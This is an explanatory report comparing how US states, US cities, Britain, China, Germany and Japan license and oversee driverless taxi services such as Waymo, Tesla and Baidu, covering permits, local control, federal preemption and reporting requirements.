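Waymo went through California's stages before the mileage thresholds existed. It first received a driverless testing permit, the first step in the table (The Verge Today, 2018). The following summer, it became the fourth company to join the CPUC's pilot program, after Zoox, AutoX and Pony.ai, Andrew Hawkins reported. CPUC (2022) announced the first permits to charge fares with a safety driver, and the commission's list of program approvals gives the later dates.

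| Date | What Waymo could now do in California | Agency |
|---|---|---|
| October 2018 | Test with nobody in the car | DMV |
| July 2019 | Carry passengers free, with a safety driver | CPUC |
| February 2022 | Charge fares, with a safety driver | CPUC |
| November 2022 | Carry passengers free, with no driver | CPUC |
| August 2023 | Charge fares in San Francisco, with no driver | CPUC |

Waymo took four years and nine months to go from driverless testing to driverless fares. Regulators caused part of the delay, because California had no program that let companies charge for driverless rides until CPUC (2020) created one that November. The rest reflects both the pace of the technology and the number of approvals, but the dates alone don't show how much each contributed.

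More than 60 companies held California testing permits when Waymo joined the pilot in 2019. In 2023, only Waymo and Cruise had permission to charge for driverless rides. Many of the others had run out of money or changed their plans, so the permits were not the only obstacle.

Newer companies may move faster. Nuro expects to carry the public just over a year after it first tested the Lucid robotaxis, although it already had years of experience with other vehicles.

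Expansion can still be slow for an established operator. Waymo waited six and a half months for the commission's August 2026 approval. The approval let it extend its service across the Bay Area and Los Angeles and add Sacramento and San Diego, according to *Waymo gets regulatory approval to scale up robotaxi service across California* (Sinkewicz, 2026). *Like it or not, Waymo is ready to fully launch* (Aere, 2026) described this as the final approval for San Diego.

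### Taking permission back

The 2026 rules also let the California DMV restrict a company without suspending it. The DMV can cut the number of cars, shrink the operating area, shorten the hours, rule out certain weather or types of road, or require safety drivers again. A regulator that can only warn a company or shut it down may hesitate to act on a problem that affects one kind of road.

The DMV must normally give a company 30 days' notice before suspending or restricting its deployment permit. It can act at once if it finds an "imminent hazard", which the rules define as a substantial likelihood of severe injury before officials could finish investigating. The DMV used this power in November 2026 to ban Waymo from freeways. The rules set no deadline for the DMV to respond once Waymo sends data showing a fix.

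The order affected Waymo's service well outside California. Waymo had been using freeways in five of its 13 operating areas, according to Aguilar Prieto, and three of them were Phoenix, Miami and Austin. The company stopped freeway driving there as well, although California's DMV has no authority in Arizona, Florida or Texas. Those states benefited from California's oversight only because Waymo chose to apply the restriction everywhere.

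### Arizona's signed statement

Arizona has no sequence of permits. Governor Doug Ducey opened the state's roads to testing by executive order in 2015, and legislators wrote the current system into law in 2021. A company that wants to run cars with nobody inside files a written statement with the state Department of Transportation. In it, the company affirms that the cars

- meet federal safety standards or have an exemption
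- can obey traffic law
- can reach a safe stop if the driving system fails
- have the registration and insurance that the state requires.

The company also gives the state's Department of Public Safety a plan for how police officers should deal with the cars. To charge fares, it needs the same kind of permit as Uber. The law does not require a minimum number of test miles or a safety case.

Waymo got its Arizona ride-hailing permit in January 2018. It opened driverless rides to the general public in the Phoenix area in October 2020, almost three years before it could charge for them in San Francisco. The best argument for Arizona's approach is that Phoenix riders had a working service while California was still writing rules, and that Waymo tested its cars thoroughly without a state mileage requirement.

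The argument against relying on a company's judgment is the 2018 crash in Tempe, since no state official had to review Uber's decisions to put one operator in each car and switch off Volvo's emergency braking. Governor Ducey suspended Uber's testing eight days after the crash, when the company had already stopped. Under this system, safety depends largely on how careful the company is, and the state may not find out that a company is careless until someone is hurt.

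### Texas adds an authorization

A 2017 Texas law allowed driverless cars without state approval. *Automated Vehicle (AV) Testing and Operation Support*, a summary from the U.S. Department of Energy's Alternative Fuels Data Center, lists the main conditions: a car had to obey traffic law, carry a recording device, and be registered and insured. In 2021, according to TxDOT's *Current Texas laws*, legislators also exempted cars built only for automated driving from state equipment rules meant to help a human driver. This exemption is useful to companies whose cars have no steering wheel.

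The Texas Legislature changed its approach in 2025 with *S.B. No. 2807*, which requires a company to get authorization from the state DMV before it carries passengers or goods commercially in driverless vehicles. Applications opened on 21 April 2026, according to the Texas DMV's *Texas Rolls Out Authorization System for Commercial Automated Motor Vehicles* (2026), and enforcement began on 28 May.

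The requirement applies only when no human driver is aboard, so a company can still test with a safety driver without asking permission. This is nearly the reverse of New York, where the testing rules are written for cars with a safety driver and the law has no provision for anything beyond that stage.

Texas DMV's *Senate Bill 2807 (89R) Law Enforcement Information Sheet* (2026) lists for police officers what a commercial operator must have. Besides the authorization, the operator needs a plan for first responders filed with the Texas Department of Public Safety, registration, ordinary liability insurance and a device that records data for use after a crash. The car must also be able to follow traffic law. As in Arizona, the company vouches for most of this itself, and the state sets no minimum number of test miles.

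The main change is that Texas can now restrict or revoke an operator's authorization if the operator stops meeting the conditions, the Tesla fan site TeslaMagz reported in May. The Texas DMV has also opened an online process for the public to report serious safety concerns, according to its *Texas Begins Enforcement of Commercial Automated Vehicle Requirements* (2026). Complaints are useful, but they favor problems that a bystander can see. A car that stops across a bus lane will probably generate several, while one that brakes too late for a cyclist and narrowly misses may generate none.

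Nevada instead limits the size of each company's fleet. On 20 August 2026 the Nevada Transportation Authority (2026) approved paid driverless service by three companies in Clark County, which includes Las Vegas. Tesla may run up to 5,000 cars in its first 12 months, while Waymo and Aviari Services may run up to 1,000 each. None may serve the Las Vegas airport without separate permission from the county.

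Tesla's limit is larger than Waymo's entire national fleet was in June, so the limits can hardly reflect the two companies' records and more likely reflect what each company asked for. A limit that high does little to contain a fault in the first year, but it gives the authority a reason to review the fleet again before it grows further.

### How states classify Tesla

New York City treats Tesla's Cybercabs as supervised cars that need no testing permit. Texas and California each put the company's service in a different category.

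Tesla runs a driverless taxi service in Texas. It began with a limited pilot in Austin in 2025, with an employee in the front passenger seat, and later removed the employee. TeslaMagz reported that the service reached parts of Dallas and Houston in April 2026 with no supervision in the car from the start. In early September, Tesla put dozens of Cybercabs without steering wheels or brake pedals into service in Austin, according to San Angelo LIVE!'s *Tesla Launches Steering Wheel-Free Cybercabs in Austin* (2026). Those cars cannot be classed as Level 2, because a person inside cannot take over. They fall under the new Texas law, which covers commercial service in Level 4 and Level 5 vehicles.

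Tesla's registered fleet in Texas is growing quickly. The state register listed 1,107 Cybercabs by 29 November, including 285 added on a single day (Hale, 2026, *Tesla Registers 1,107 Cybercabs in Texas*). Volunteer riders had logged only 518 of them. Registration lets Tesla use a car on the road but doesn't show that the car is carrying passengers, and the volunteers will miss some that are. The number in service is probably between the two figures.

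Tesla opened a ride service in the Bay Area in July 2025 with a person in the driver's seat of every car. California counts only Levels 3 to 5 as autonomous, and Tesla described its system as supervised, so the law treated the service as chauffeured rides in cars with driver assistance. Tesla could run it with an ordinary charter carrier's permit, without a DMV deployment permit or the CPUC's permits for autonomous service.

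That arrangement got Tesla into the market quickly but brings it no closer to a driverless service there. California requires a company to drive 50,000 miles in autonomous mode under a testing permit, so miles that a chauffeur drives with a supervised system do not count. A Cybercab without a steering wheel cannot use the chauffeur route. To deploy it in California, Tesla would have to show that the car meets every applicable federal standard or has an exemption, and federal officials opened an audit on that subject in September.

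California may yet regulate supervised and autonomous cars the same way. CPUC (2025) opened a new round of rulemaking that August, covering driver-assistance systems and partnerships between robotaxi companies and other carriers. Tesla (2026) filed comments in February. A rule that treated supervised cars as autonomous would put Tesla's Bay Area rides under the same permits as Waymo's.

It is reasonable to argue for leaving the categories alone, because a licensed driver who watches the road is responsible for a Level 2 car, and regulators already know how to license drivers and carriers. But when a company uses the same brand for both kinds of service, riders may not know which one they are getting. The person in the front seat also has the same tiring job that caused trouble for Uber's operator in Tempe, without the training standards that New York requires of Waymo.

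### Places still deciding

When WPXI reported on Waymo's Pittsburgh tests in September 2026, Pennsylvania had not yet let the company run its cars there without a safety driver. The cars drove themselves with a trained specialist at the wheel, initially around downtown and a little beyond. Waymo said it was working with the city and state and hoped to start a commercial service soon.

A 2022 law already lets the Pennsylvania Department of Transportation certify companies to run highly automated vehicles, with or without a person on board. Waymo therefore needed the department's approval, and its test record could help it get certified. A paid service would probably also need permission from the state's Public Utility Commission, which licenses taxis and app-based carriers in Pittsburgh.

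In March 2025, Waymo announced that it would start driverless rides in Washington, D.C., in 2026. Since 2012, District law had required a person in the control seat, ready to take over, so the D.C. Council would have to legalize driverless rides first.

New York is in the same position. Good test results can persuade an agency that has the power to approve driverless taxis, but legislators also hear from unions, taxi owners and each other, and they do not have to hold a vote no matter how many miles the cars drive safely.

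The table sets New York beside the four other states, as of late 2026.

| State | Who decides | Safety driver required? | Evidence demanded | Cost to the company | Power to suspend |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York | State DMV, then the city DOT for tests in New York City | Always | Signed claim that the car and its safety driver are safer than a human driver, crash history, a test drive with officials | City fee of $5,000 a year, $5 million in insurance, a safety driver's wages in every car | The city can halt tests within 24 hours |
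| California | DMV for driving, CPUC for passengers and fares | For the first 50,000 miles | 50,000 test miles at each stage, plus a safety case | $3,600 for each testing permit, $3,275 for deployment, $5 million in cover | The DMV can restrict, suspend or revoke, immediately if it finds an imminent hazard |
| Arizona | Department of Transportation | No | The company's signed statement and a plan for police | Ordinary registration and insurance | The governor suspended Uber's tests in 2018 |
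| Texas | State DMV, since May 2026 | No | An application and a plan for first responders | Registration, insurance and a data recorder | The DMV can restrict or revoke an authorization |
| Pennsylvania | Department of Transportation | Until the department approves driverless running | The company's certification that its cars comply with the law | Insurance, and safety drivers' wages while it waits | The department can withdraw its certificate |

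## How do other countries license driverless taxis?

Britain, China and Germany have a legal route to driverless taxis, but they give the decision to different levels of government. In Britain, a national agency grants the permit and the city can veto it. Chinese cities grant permits themselves and remove the safety operator in stages. In Germany, a federal agency approves the car and a state approves the streets where it can operate. By October 2026, companies were running fully driverless passenger services in several American and Chinese cities but nowhere in Europe, according to *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026), a report by the Transport Committee of the London Assembly, the elected body that scrutinizes the city's mayor.

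### Britain's permanent law and its pilot scheme

The legal basis in Britain is the UK Parliament's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* (2024), most of which is not yet in force. The government plans to bring in the rest in the second half of 2027. According to its guidance for local authorities, *Automated passenger service permits* (2026), the government will then have to authorize a vehicle before anyone can use it as self-driving, and named organizations will be responsible for it.

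An "authorised self-driving entity", usually the developer or manufacturer, must make sure the car keeps meeting the safety standards, so it has to fix a software fault that sends a robotaxi into a closed road. If nobody is in the driver's seat, the car also needs a "no user-in-charge operator" to detect and deal with problems during the trip, such as getting a stranded car out of a bus lane. A taxi service also needs a passenger permit holder, who is responsible when a rider feels unsafe. One company can hold all three roles.

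In June 2025 the British government decided to allow small pilots before the full system was ready, and the permit rules took effect on 15 May 2026. To run its six test cars in London with nobody at the wheel, Eastline would need three approvals.

| Approval | Who decides | What it settles |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle special order | Vehicle Certification Agency | Whether the car may break rules written for human drivers, such as the ban on leaving a vehicle unattended |
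| Listing as self-driving | Transport secretary | Whether the car can drive itself safely and lawfully |
| Passenger permit | Driver and Vehicle Standards Agency (DVSA), if the local taxi licensing authority consents | Whether the company is fit to carry the public |

In Britain, the Department for Transport's *Self-driving vehicle pilot scheme* (2026) requires the driving system to be free from unreasonable risk and at least as safe as "a competent and careful human driver". California uses only the first requirement, and New York City uses a vaguer version of the second. The British wording rules out a comparison with averages that include drunk and distracted drivers, but it gives no crash rate for the competent driver.

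British officials would also check the evidence themselves. Eastline would submit a safety case, and officials would audit how the company produced it. They would then run spot tests on roads, on a track and in simulation, and visit the operations center before launch. New York City instead accepts a signed certification and a test drive. Britain sets no minimum test mileage, so a small company with good evidence could qualify sooner there than in California.

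The scheme has some gaps. Much of the assessment follows a United Nations regulation on automated driving that was still a draft when the department published its guidance in March 2026. The department also expects cars without a driver's seat or manual controls probably can't meet current vehicle approval rules, which would exclude Zoox's robotaxi and the Cybercabs that have no steering wheel.

A pilot permit will probably last no more than 12 to 18 months. The regulations allow up to five years, and the government charges no fee for now, according to Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology regulation.

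### London's yes or no

Transport for London (TfL), which runs the city's public transport and licenses its taxis and minicabs, must consent before Eastline can get a passenger permit. The act gives TfL six weeks to answer the DVSA's request. If it doesn't reply in that time, or refuses without giving written reasons, the law treats it as having agreed. A refusal with written reasons ends the application, and the act provides no specific right of appeal.

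TfL can only accept or refuse the service as Eastline describes it. If it wants fewer cars or a smaller area, it has to persuade the company before the formal request arrives. Christine Calderato, TfL's strategy director, told the Assembly committee that "we have no further ongoing role once vehicles are out on the street" (Wright, 2026, *London, not Whitehall, should be in charge of 'robotaxi' rollout*).

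A company that wants to add driverless taxis in London has to ask Transport for London (TfL) for consent again, so TfL could agree to 20 cars and reconsider when the company asks for 200. TfL has much less influence over a service that is going badly. The Driver and Vehicle Standards Agency (DVSA) monitors the permit and can restrict or suspend it, and only has to notify TfL and consider its views.

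TfL also has no duty to judge whether the cars drive safely, because that is the national agencies' job. The committee was not convinced that safety claims based on American cities would hold on London's streets. The act doesn't list acceptable grounds for refusal, so TfL could probably refuse over such doubts, but it would be second-guessing engineers who had seen more of the evidence.

The committee wants the government to transfer the permit power to TfL. It also said it had not heard enough evidence to welcome driverless services. Mayor Sadiq Khan has also been seeking more powers and has raised the possibility of capping the number of cars, according to EconoTimes' *Khan Seeks More Robotaxi Powers; London Assembly Urges TfL Fleet Cap* (2026), which cites the Guardian.

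### The London pilots in late 2026

London's first commercial service doesn't use the new permits. Uber and the British developer Wayve began carrying paying passengers on 3 September 2026 in cars that TfL had licensed as ordinary private hire vehicles (minicabs). A licensed driver must therefore sit at the wheel, ready to intervene, and remains legally responsible for the whole trip (Popa, 2026, *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat*).

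London's supervised robocab service is very small. Transport for London (TfL) limited it to 15 cars for a one-year trial, according to the London Assembly's *Transport Committee responds to TfL approval of supervised robocab service in London* (2026). Kersley's *Why driverless taxis aren’t coming to London this year* (2026) reports that the service started with 12 cars, on an app with 45,000 other licensed drivers.

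Two other groups also want to run driverless taxis in London. Freenow, a taxi app owned by Lyft, began testing cars from the Chinese company Baidu in the borough of Brent in July, with safety operators aboard. It expects to offer public rides in 2027. Waymo has published a "Vision for London" and says it is ready to earn the city's consent.

None of the three had formally applied for a driverless permit by 15 October, Wright reported, so nobody knows how long approval takes. The route had been open for five months by then. The government had promised robotaxis in London by spring 2026. Anonymous sources told the Financial Times that TfL had caused the delay by not producing the guidance companies needed, while Kersley blamed disputes inside TfL, city politics and the limits of the technology. TfL was still drafting its guidance in October, which is a plausible reason for companies to wait,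 since applying without knowing TfL's criteria would risk a refusal they couldn't negotiate.

### China's stages

Under China's national guidelines, a company needs the city government's approval to run robotaxis without staff on board. The city also decides where the cars run and how many there are. A company typically starts in one district, often a development zone with wide new roads, and the city relies mainly on the company's record there when deciding whether to approve the next stage.

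Beijing removed the safety driver in stages. In November 2021 it let Baidu and Pony.ai, another Chinese developer, charge fares in a suburban zone with a safety driver at the wheel. From April 2022 the safety driver could sit in the front passenger seat, and later in the back. In July 2023 the city allowed paid rides in the zone with no staff in the car. The process took about 20 months, slightly longer than Waymo took to go from supervised to driverless paid rides in California.

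The passenger-seat stage is a useful compromise. Someone in the passenger seat can't steer around a pedestrian, so the trips show how well the software drives on its own. That person can still stop the car and help riders. Tesla voluntarily did something similar in Austin.

Wuhan, a city of more than 13 million people, moved faster and let Baidu start charging for driverless rides in August 2022, at first with five cars that ran during the day in part of one development zone. By 2024 the fleet had grown to about 400.

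On the evening of 31 March 2026, between 80 and 100 of Baidu's cars stopped on Wuhan's ring roads and other main routes, according to *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. The cars had lost contact with Baidu's cloud platform, which triggered a safe stop in live traffic. Several drivers ran into the back of stationary robotaxis. One passenger was stuck on an elevated road for almost two hours, unable to get help through the emergency button or the car's phone, until traffic police arrived. Police reported no injuries, according to the AI Incident Database, which lists 100 or more stopped cars.

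This failure was worse than San Francisco's in one respect, because Baidu's cars stopped after a fault in the company's own system, while Waymo's were waiting for advice during a citywide power cut. A trial with five cars would hardly have exposed the danger, since five cars that lose their connection are only a nuisance. A hundred can block a city's main roads, so a fleet needs fresh scrutiny as it grows.

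Baidu's service in Wuhan closed the next day, and on 9 July most of the cars were still parked under covers. *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis* (San Vicente, 2026) reports that officials also suspended robotaxi authorizations in China for several months and had restored them by 23 July. By November a reporter for Spring News (2026), a Thai outlet, could ride in a Baidu taxi with no driver in Shanghai.

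A draft of China's mandatory national safety standard, finished in June, would require the car's own system to handle the situation sensibly when the connection is unstable or remote assistance fails, without passing it to remote staff. Cities would still decide whether to admit a company, but they would no longer have to work out that requirement themselves.

### Germany and Japan: the car and its streets

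Under Germany's 2021 law, the Federal Motor Transport Authority approves the vehicle, and the authority that each state designates approves the "defined operating area", the streets where it may run without a driver. The manufacturer must show that the car can do all the driving there, obey traffic law and reach a safe stop by itself. When a crash is unavoidable, the car must give the highest priority to human life and may not weigh people by personal characteristics such as age.

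A German city's influence depends partly on whether it is also a state. Hamburg and Berlin are, so they approve their own streets for driverless vehicles, whereas Munich depends on Bavaria's approval. A taxi operator also needs a license under ordinary passenger transport law.

Germany's law took effect in July 2021, but more than five years later the country still had no fully driverless passenger service. Volkswagen's subsidiary MOIA has tested in Hamburg with safety drivers. A clear legal route evidently isn't enough without a company whose cars are ready, so state law may not be the only reason New York has no robotaxis.

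Japan has used a similar division since April 2023. The transport ministry approves the vehicle, and the prefecture's public safety commission, which oversees its police, permits the operation. The commission must first consult the local mayor, and the service must benefit residents. The first operator, in the small town of Eiheiji, got its vehicle approval in March 2023 and its operating permission that May. But its vehicles are slow carts on a former railway line, so those few weeks are a poor guide to how long a taxi service in Tokyo would wait.

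### What New York could borrow

New York City could adopt the British safety benchmark on its own, because the current standard, "more safely than a human driver," comes from a city rule. Changing it to "a competent and careful human driver" would answer one of the critics' objections. The city DOT could also commission spot tests, but it would need engineers or contractors to run them, which may not be worth the money for eight supervised cars.

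London's supervised service is probably the closest model for what New York could do next. The Taxi and Limousine Commission could change its rules to let a company with a testing permit carry paying passengers in a few cars for a year, with a TLC-licensed driver at the wheel. The city would learn how the service affects riders, curb space and dispatchers without the cars replacing any drivers. But the state law covers only tests and demonstrations, so a permanent paid service might need the legislature's approval. The company would also have to pay drivers with no assurance that it could ever run the cars without them.

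New York would need a change in state law to adopt the Chinese stages. If legislators allowed the safety driver to move to the passenger seat, the city could gather evidence that supervised tests can't provide. Before any car ran empty, the state could also require the company to cut the data link on purpose, first to one car and then to many, and show where the cars stop.

New York State would also have to grant any local veto like TfL's, and it matters a good deal what happens when a local government does not act. Governor Hochul's withdrawn plan would have kept robotaxis out of a town that did nothing, while the British rule counts six weeks of inaction as consent. The British default stops an authority from blocking a service by ignoring it, but it is hard on a small place with no staff to study an application. New York City has the staff, so a deadline and a duty to give written reasons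 would be reasonable there, provided the state also let the city attach conditions to its consent.

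## How much say does a city have?

American cities get their legal powers from their states, so a state legislature can pass a law barring its cities from regulating robotaxis. Lawyers call this preemption. Pickar (2026) reported in *Portland moves to regulate robotaxis* that more than 16 states had passed such laws by July, and that none of the 12 American cities with robotaxis at the time could regulate them.

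New York City has more say than most cities. It requires its own testing permit in addition to the state's, and its Taxi and Limousine Commission (TLC) licenses taxis and app-hailed cars. When the state legalized app rides upstate in 2017, it kept the city's licensing system in place. But the state legislature could take away either power.

### What A11500 would leave the city

Bill A11500 would do some of that. Under its text (New York State Legislature, *A. 11500*), no municipality could "enact or keep in force" taxes, fees, performance standards or other requirements specific to driverless vehicles, automated driving systems or the networks that dispatch them. If courts applied the clause to New York City, the city could no longer require its testing permit.

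The city's power under this law depends on whether a rule is specific to driverless cars. If Eastline, the hypothetical company with six test cars, were driving from 96th Street to Union Square, the city could still ticket a car for stopping in a bus lane or close Broadway for a street fair, because those rules apply to everybody. It could not cap the number of robotaxis or charge them a special fee per mile.

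The TLC's refusal to allow self-driving cars in for-hire service would probably end too, since it singles out automated driving. Eastline would still need a person at the wheel in Manhattan. But with a licensed driver and the ordinary TLC licenses, it might be able to sell rides there, which it can't do now.

The upstate cities of Albany and Troy could not keep robotaxis off a street outside a hospital unless they also kept other cars off it. *Autonomous Vehicle Authorization*, a joint memo from February, recommended that the legislature let municipalities create zones that exclude robotaxis, and incentive zones to draw them to places with poor transit.

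### San Francisco against the state

San Francisco licenses taxis, but a state commission, the CPUC, decides who may run robotaxi services there. In 2023 Waymo and Cruise asked the commission to let them charge for driverless rides throughout the city at all hours.

City officials objected. The fire department had logged more than 50 incidents that year in which robotaxis got in its way, for example by blocking fire engines or driving into emergency scenes. The city wanted the companies to expand in steps and report more data as they did.

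The commission approved both companies on 10 August 2023, by three votes to one. The next evening, about ten Cruise cars stalled in the North Beach neighborhood and blocked traffic. The city attorney, David Chiu, asked the commission to pause its decision and then went to court in December. The challenge did not stop the service, which Waymo has since expanded.

The state DMV had already suspended Cruise when the city sued. The city had more success with legislators than with the commission, since its complaints led to the 2024 law behind the requirement to answer emergency officials within 30 seconds.

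Other Californian cities have the same problem. In September 2026 San Diego's council passed a resolution calling for local control (*City Council Passes Resolution Calling for Local Control Over Autonomous Vehicles*, The San Diego Voice & Viewpoint, 2026). The vote followed months of headlines about driverless taxis impeding first responders (Trevellyan, *San Diego City Council calls for more safeguards surrounding robotaxis*, 2026). The resolution can only ask the state to act. Waymo opened its San Diego service to everyone a month later.

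Texas cities have even less say. The 2017 law that allowed driverless cars also barred cities from imposing a franchise or any other regulation on how the cars operate. In late 2025, after Waymo cars had repeatedly passed stopped school buses in Austin, the school district asked the company to keep its cars off the road while buses were running. The district could not require this, and Waymo declined, issuing a software recall instead.

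Arizona also keeps the decision at the state level, so Phoenix has no permit to grant or refuse.

### Minneapolis and its mayor

Minnesota has no law on driverless cars, so its cities have been trying to fill the gap. The legislature ended its 2026 session without passing a law. Brad Tabke, the Democratic co-chair of the House transportation committee, said Republicans wanted the industry's wording and Democrats wanted safety guardrails, according to CBS News' *Waymo's future in Twin Cities uncertain* (2026). Tabke believes that current law does not allow driverless cars. Others call it a gray area, because traffic law assumes a driver who can be held responsible but doesn't mention cars without one.

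Waymo has been testing in Minneapolis since late 2025 with people at the wheel. In September 2026 several council members proposed an ordinance that would require a "human monitor" in the driver's seat of every robotaxi. Monitors would need a driver's license and would earn at least the minimum wage, and companies would need a city license. The rules would start in October 2027, which the sponsors said left time to adjust them. According to MPR News' *As Waymo test-driving continues, Minneapolis considers autonomous vehicle restrictions* (2026), council member Robin Wonsley called the ordinance "very basic protection" while the city worked on fuller rules, and council member Jamal Osman said that drivers spend their pay locally while Waymo's fares go to Silicon Valley.

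The Minneapolis City Council passed the ordinance on 1 October, and Mayor Jacob Frey explained his veto on television the next day, as Longworth (2026) reported in *Minneapolis Mayor on robotaxi regulation veto*. He objected partly because requiring a driver in a driverless car doesn't make sense, according to KYMA's *Minneapolis Mayor vetoes new robotaxi rules* (2026). In MPR News' *Minneapolis City Council to vote on robotaxi regulation Thursday* (2026), a spokesperson gave two more reasons, calling the ordinance "a back door ban" and saying it would invite the state to preempt the city. Frey wants the state to write the rules.

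The override vote failed 7–5 on 15 October, short of the nine votes the sponsors needed, according to CBS News' *Minneapolis City Council fails to override mayor's veto on driverless vehicle ordinance*. Wonsley promised to try again. The same week, neighboring St. Paul told its planning commission to study possible rules on safety, data-sharing and worker protections (MPR News' *Minneapolis City Council fails to override mayoral veto of autonomous rideshare rules* (2026)).

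Frey was probably right about the ban. Minneapolis's minimum wage is roughly $16 an hour, so a monitor in each car for 16 hours a day would add about $11 to the cost of a ride, assuming the cars were as busy as Waymo's are in California. But if Tabke is right about state law, driverless taxis are already illegal in the city, and the ordinance would have added little beyond the license and the wage rule. It was also unclear whether the city had the authority to pass the ordinance.

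Frey's warning about preemption is harder to judge. Councilors in Portland, Oregon, have the same fear but drew the opposite conclusion, and want to pass their rules before the legislature meets in 2027. A bill to open Oregon to robotaxis failed last session, and the councilors expect another. Pickar reported that a council committee was considering fleet caps, limits on where cars can load, data requirements, permit fees, per-mile fees and fees for retraining drivers. One member, Sameer Kanal, wanted to require a human driver in all vehicles.

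Even if Portland passes rules before the legislature acts, a state law with a clause like the one in A11500, which covers rules a city already has, would void them. Passing rules early may still give a city something to bargain with, and it lets legislators see how the rules work.

### Boston's proposal

Boston's proposal starts with a study. Councilors Henry Santana and Erin Murphy sponsored the proposal, which went to committee in August 2025, according to the City of Boston's *City Council Committee On Government Operations Hearing On Docket #1432*. An advisory committee would recommend to the mayor whether to allow robotaxis. It would have to include the App Drivers Union and the Teamsters, according to Reason's *Driverless Cars* (2025), an article in a libertarian magazine that opposes the plan. The mayor could then set up permits, but every permit would have to require a human safety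 operator.

The study is therefore less important than it looks. Even if the committee found that the cars drove better than people, the mayor could not let one run empty unless the council changed the ordinance.

City officials had concerns besides jobs. Jascha Franklin-Hodge, then the city's streets chief, pointed out that more than 40% of the 91 million app rides in Massachusetts in 2024 began in Boston, and said Waymo had not shown it could handle the city's complex streets, according to GBH's *Driverless cars run into resistance at Boston City Council* (2025). In October 2025, the chair of the reviewing committee said the proposal needed more work before a vote, according to Claims Journal (2025). In July 2026, Pickar still listed Boston among the cities trying to pass rules.

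### What Washington decides

Federal standards cover how a vehicle is built, and most of them assume a human driver. Manufacturers must certify that their own cars meet these standards, so a company whose car has no steering wheel needs either a change in the standards or an exemption.

Zoox got its exemption in July 2026. According to Funk, Jonathan Morrison, who runs the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), said that autonomous vehicles don't really need steering wheels, windshield wipers or side mirrors. Peter Kurdock, general counsel of Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, objected that there "really was no data behind the promises" in Zoox's plan.

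Federal law also partly preempts state and city rules. Where a federal standard covers some aspect of a car's performance, such as braking, a state or city can't set a different standard for it. No federal standard covers how well an automated system has to drive, so states can decide whether a car may run empty. Zoox's exemption therefore does not let it operate in New York.

Some members of Congress want to close that gap. In 2017 the House passed the SELF DRIVE Act, which would have barred states and cities from regulating the design, construction or performance of automated vehicles but left them in control of licensing, registration, insurance and traffic law. The bill stalled in the Senate. A House bill with the same name, introduced in 2026, would revive the idea and raise the limit on exempt vehicles from 2,500 to 90,000 a year for each manufacturer.

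A law like that would probably end New York City's requirement that test cars drive "more safely than a human driver", which is effectively a performance standard. It is less clear whether the state's safety-driver rule would survive. The state could defend it as traffic law, but a company could argue that requiring a driver in a car built to drive itself regulates the car's performance. Courts might take years to decide. Any bill that Congress has not passed by 3 January 2027 will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

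### One rule or many

The best argument for a single rule is that a company's software is much the same in every city. Judging whether it drives safely takes engineers and a lot of data, and few cities have either. Having each suburb repeat the work would be wasteful, and most would do it badly.

Local rules also apply only within city limits, which taxi rides can cross. Under the ordinance Frey vetoed, a car would have needed a monitor in Minneapolis but not across the river in St. Paul. Local politics may favor existing drivers too, because they come to council meetings and few of the people who might benefit from a new service do.

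The first argument for local control is that a city's residents have to put up with the problems. When a driverless car blocks a fire engine in San Francisco, it affects people there, not a state commissioner in another part of California. City officials also know things that state agencies don't, such as which corner floods and which school has buses double-parked at three o'clock. A single statewide rule may also require very little. Texas had one for nearly nine years before the state required companies to get any approval. According to the February memo, Santa Monica officials said they could not act when residents asked them to fix problems with robotaxis.

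A sensible split would have a state or federal agency judge once whether the system drives safely, and let cities decide how the cars use their streets. These decisions are difficult to keep apart, because a city that can cap the fleet can set the cap at zero, and a fee of $20 a ride would keep robotaxis out about as well as requiring a safety driver does. A state could limit the fees and require cities to give written reasons for a cap, while still letting them decide where the cars may stop.

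### What a city can do without a permit

A city that can't license robotaxis still owns most of its streets and runs its emergency services.

| Tool | What the city can do | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Curb rules | Mark pickup zones and keep cars from stopping in bus and bike lanes | May have to apply to all cars |
| Street closures | Close roads for events, construction or emergencies, and send companies the locations | The cars have to recognize the closure |
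| Fees | Charge for all app-hailed rides, including driverless ones | Often needs the state's permission |
| City property | Set conditions at airports and on city land | Doesn't reach ordinary streets |
| Land use | Control noise and hours at charging depots | Affects the depot, not the driving |
| Agreements | Arrange training, contacts and towing with fire and police departments | The company can say no |

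San Francisco has used several of these. In 2019, after the state gave permission, its voters approved a tax on app-hailed rides that also covers autonomous vehicles. The city also owns its airport, which in 2025 gave Waymo a permit that began with staff at the wheel and moved toward public rides in stages. The city had asked the CPUC for a similar gradual approach two years earlier. New York City could not easily use airport permits this way, because the Port Authority, which New York and New Jersey control jointly, runs Kennedy and LaGuardia.

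New York State already adds a general surcharge to taxi and app rides in Manhattan below 96th Street, which would presumably apply to robotaxi rides too. The city would need the state legislature's approval for most new taxes of its own.

A city can use land-use rules to regulate the lots where a driverless taxi company parks its cars. In late 2025 Santa Monica ordered Waymo to stop charging cars overnight at two lots after neighbors complained about the beeping, and the two sides went to court.

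Agreements with fire and police departments are probably the easiest tool for a city to use, and work on them can start before any car arrives. An agreement could give dispatchers a direct number for the company, let firefighters practice moving a stalled car, and commit the company to keeping its fleet away from a large fire. Companies have a reason to sign because a video of a robotaxi blocking an ambulance hurts them everywhere. But a voluntary agreement covers only what the company will accept, and Waymo was not willing to stop operating during school-bus hours in Austin.

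## What must companies report, and who can see it?

New York City collects detailed data on self-driving tests, but Waymo's reports to the city don't seem to be public. Federal crash reports are mostly public but leave out how far the cars drove. California collects more than either, but in 2026 it dropped the takeover counts that people had long used to compare companies.

### What a company must tell New York City

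NYC DOT's rule lists nine kinds of data that a permit holder must send, and the department decides how often and in what format.

| What the company reports | What officials can learn from it |
|---|---|
| Make, model and license plate of each car | Which cars to look for on the street |
| Miles driven, in total and with the system engaged | How much testing took place |
| Places, dates and hours, and the number of staff in each car | Whether the tests stayed within the permit |
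| Median and longest shifts of the safety drivers | Whether drivers work too long to stay alert |
| Crashes | How often the cars hit something or are hit |
| Safety-related traffic violations | Whether the cars obey the law |
| Occasions when a safety driver took over | How much the software depends on the driver |
| The safety self-assessment the company last gave federal regulators | How the company describes its own approach |
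| Federal crash reports about incidents in the city | Whether the company tells both governments the same thing |

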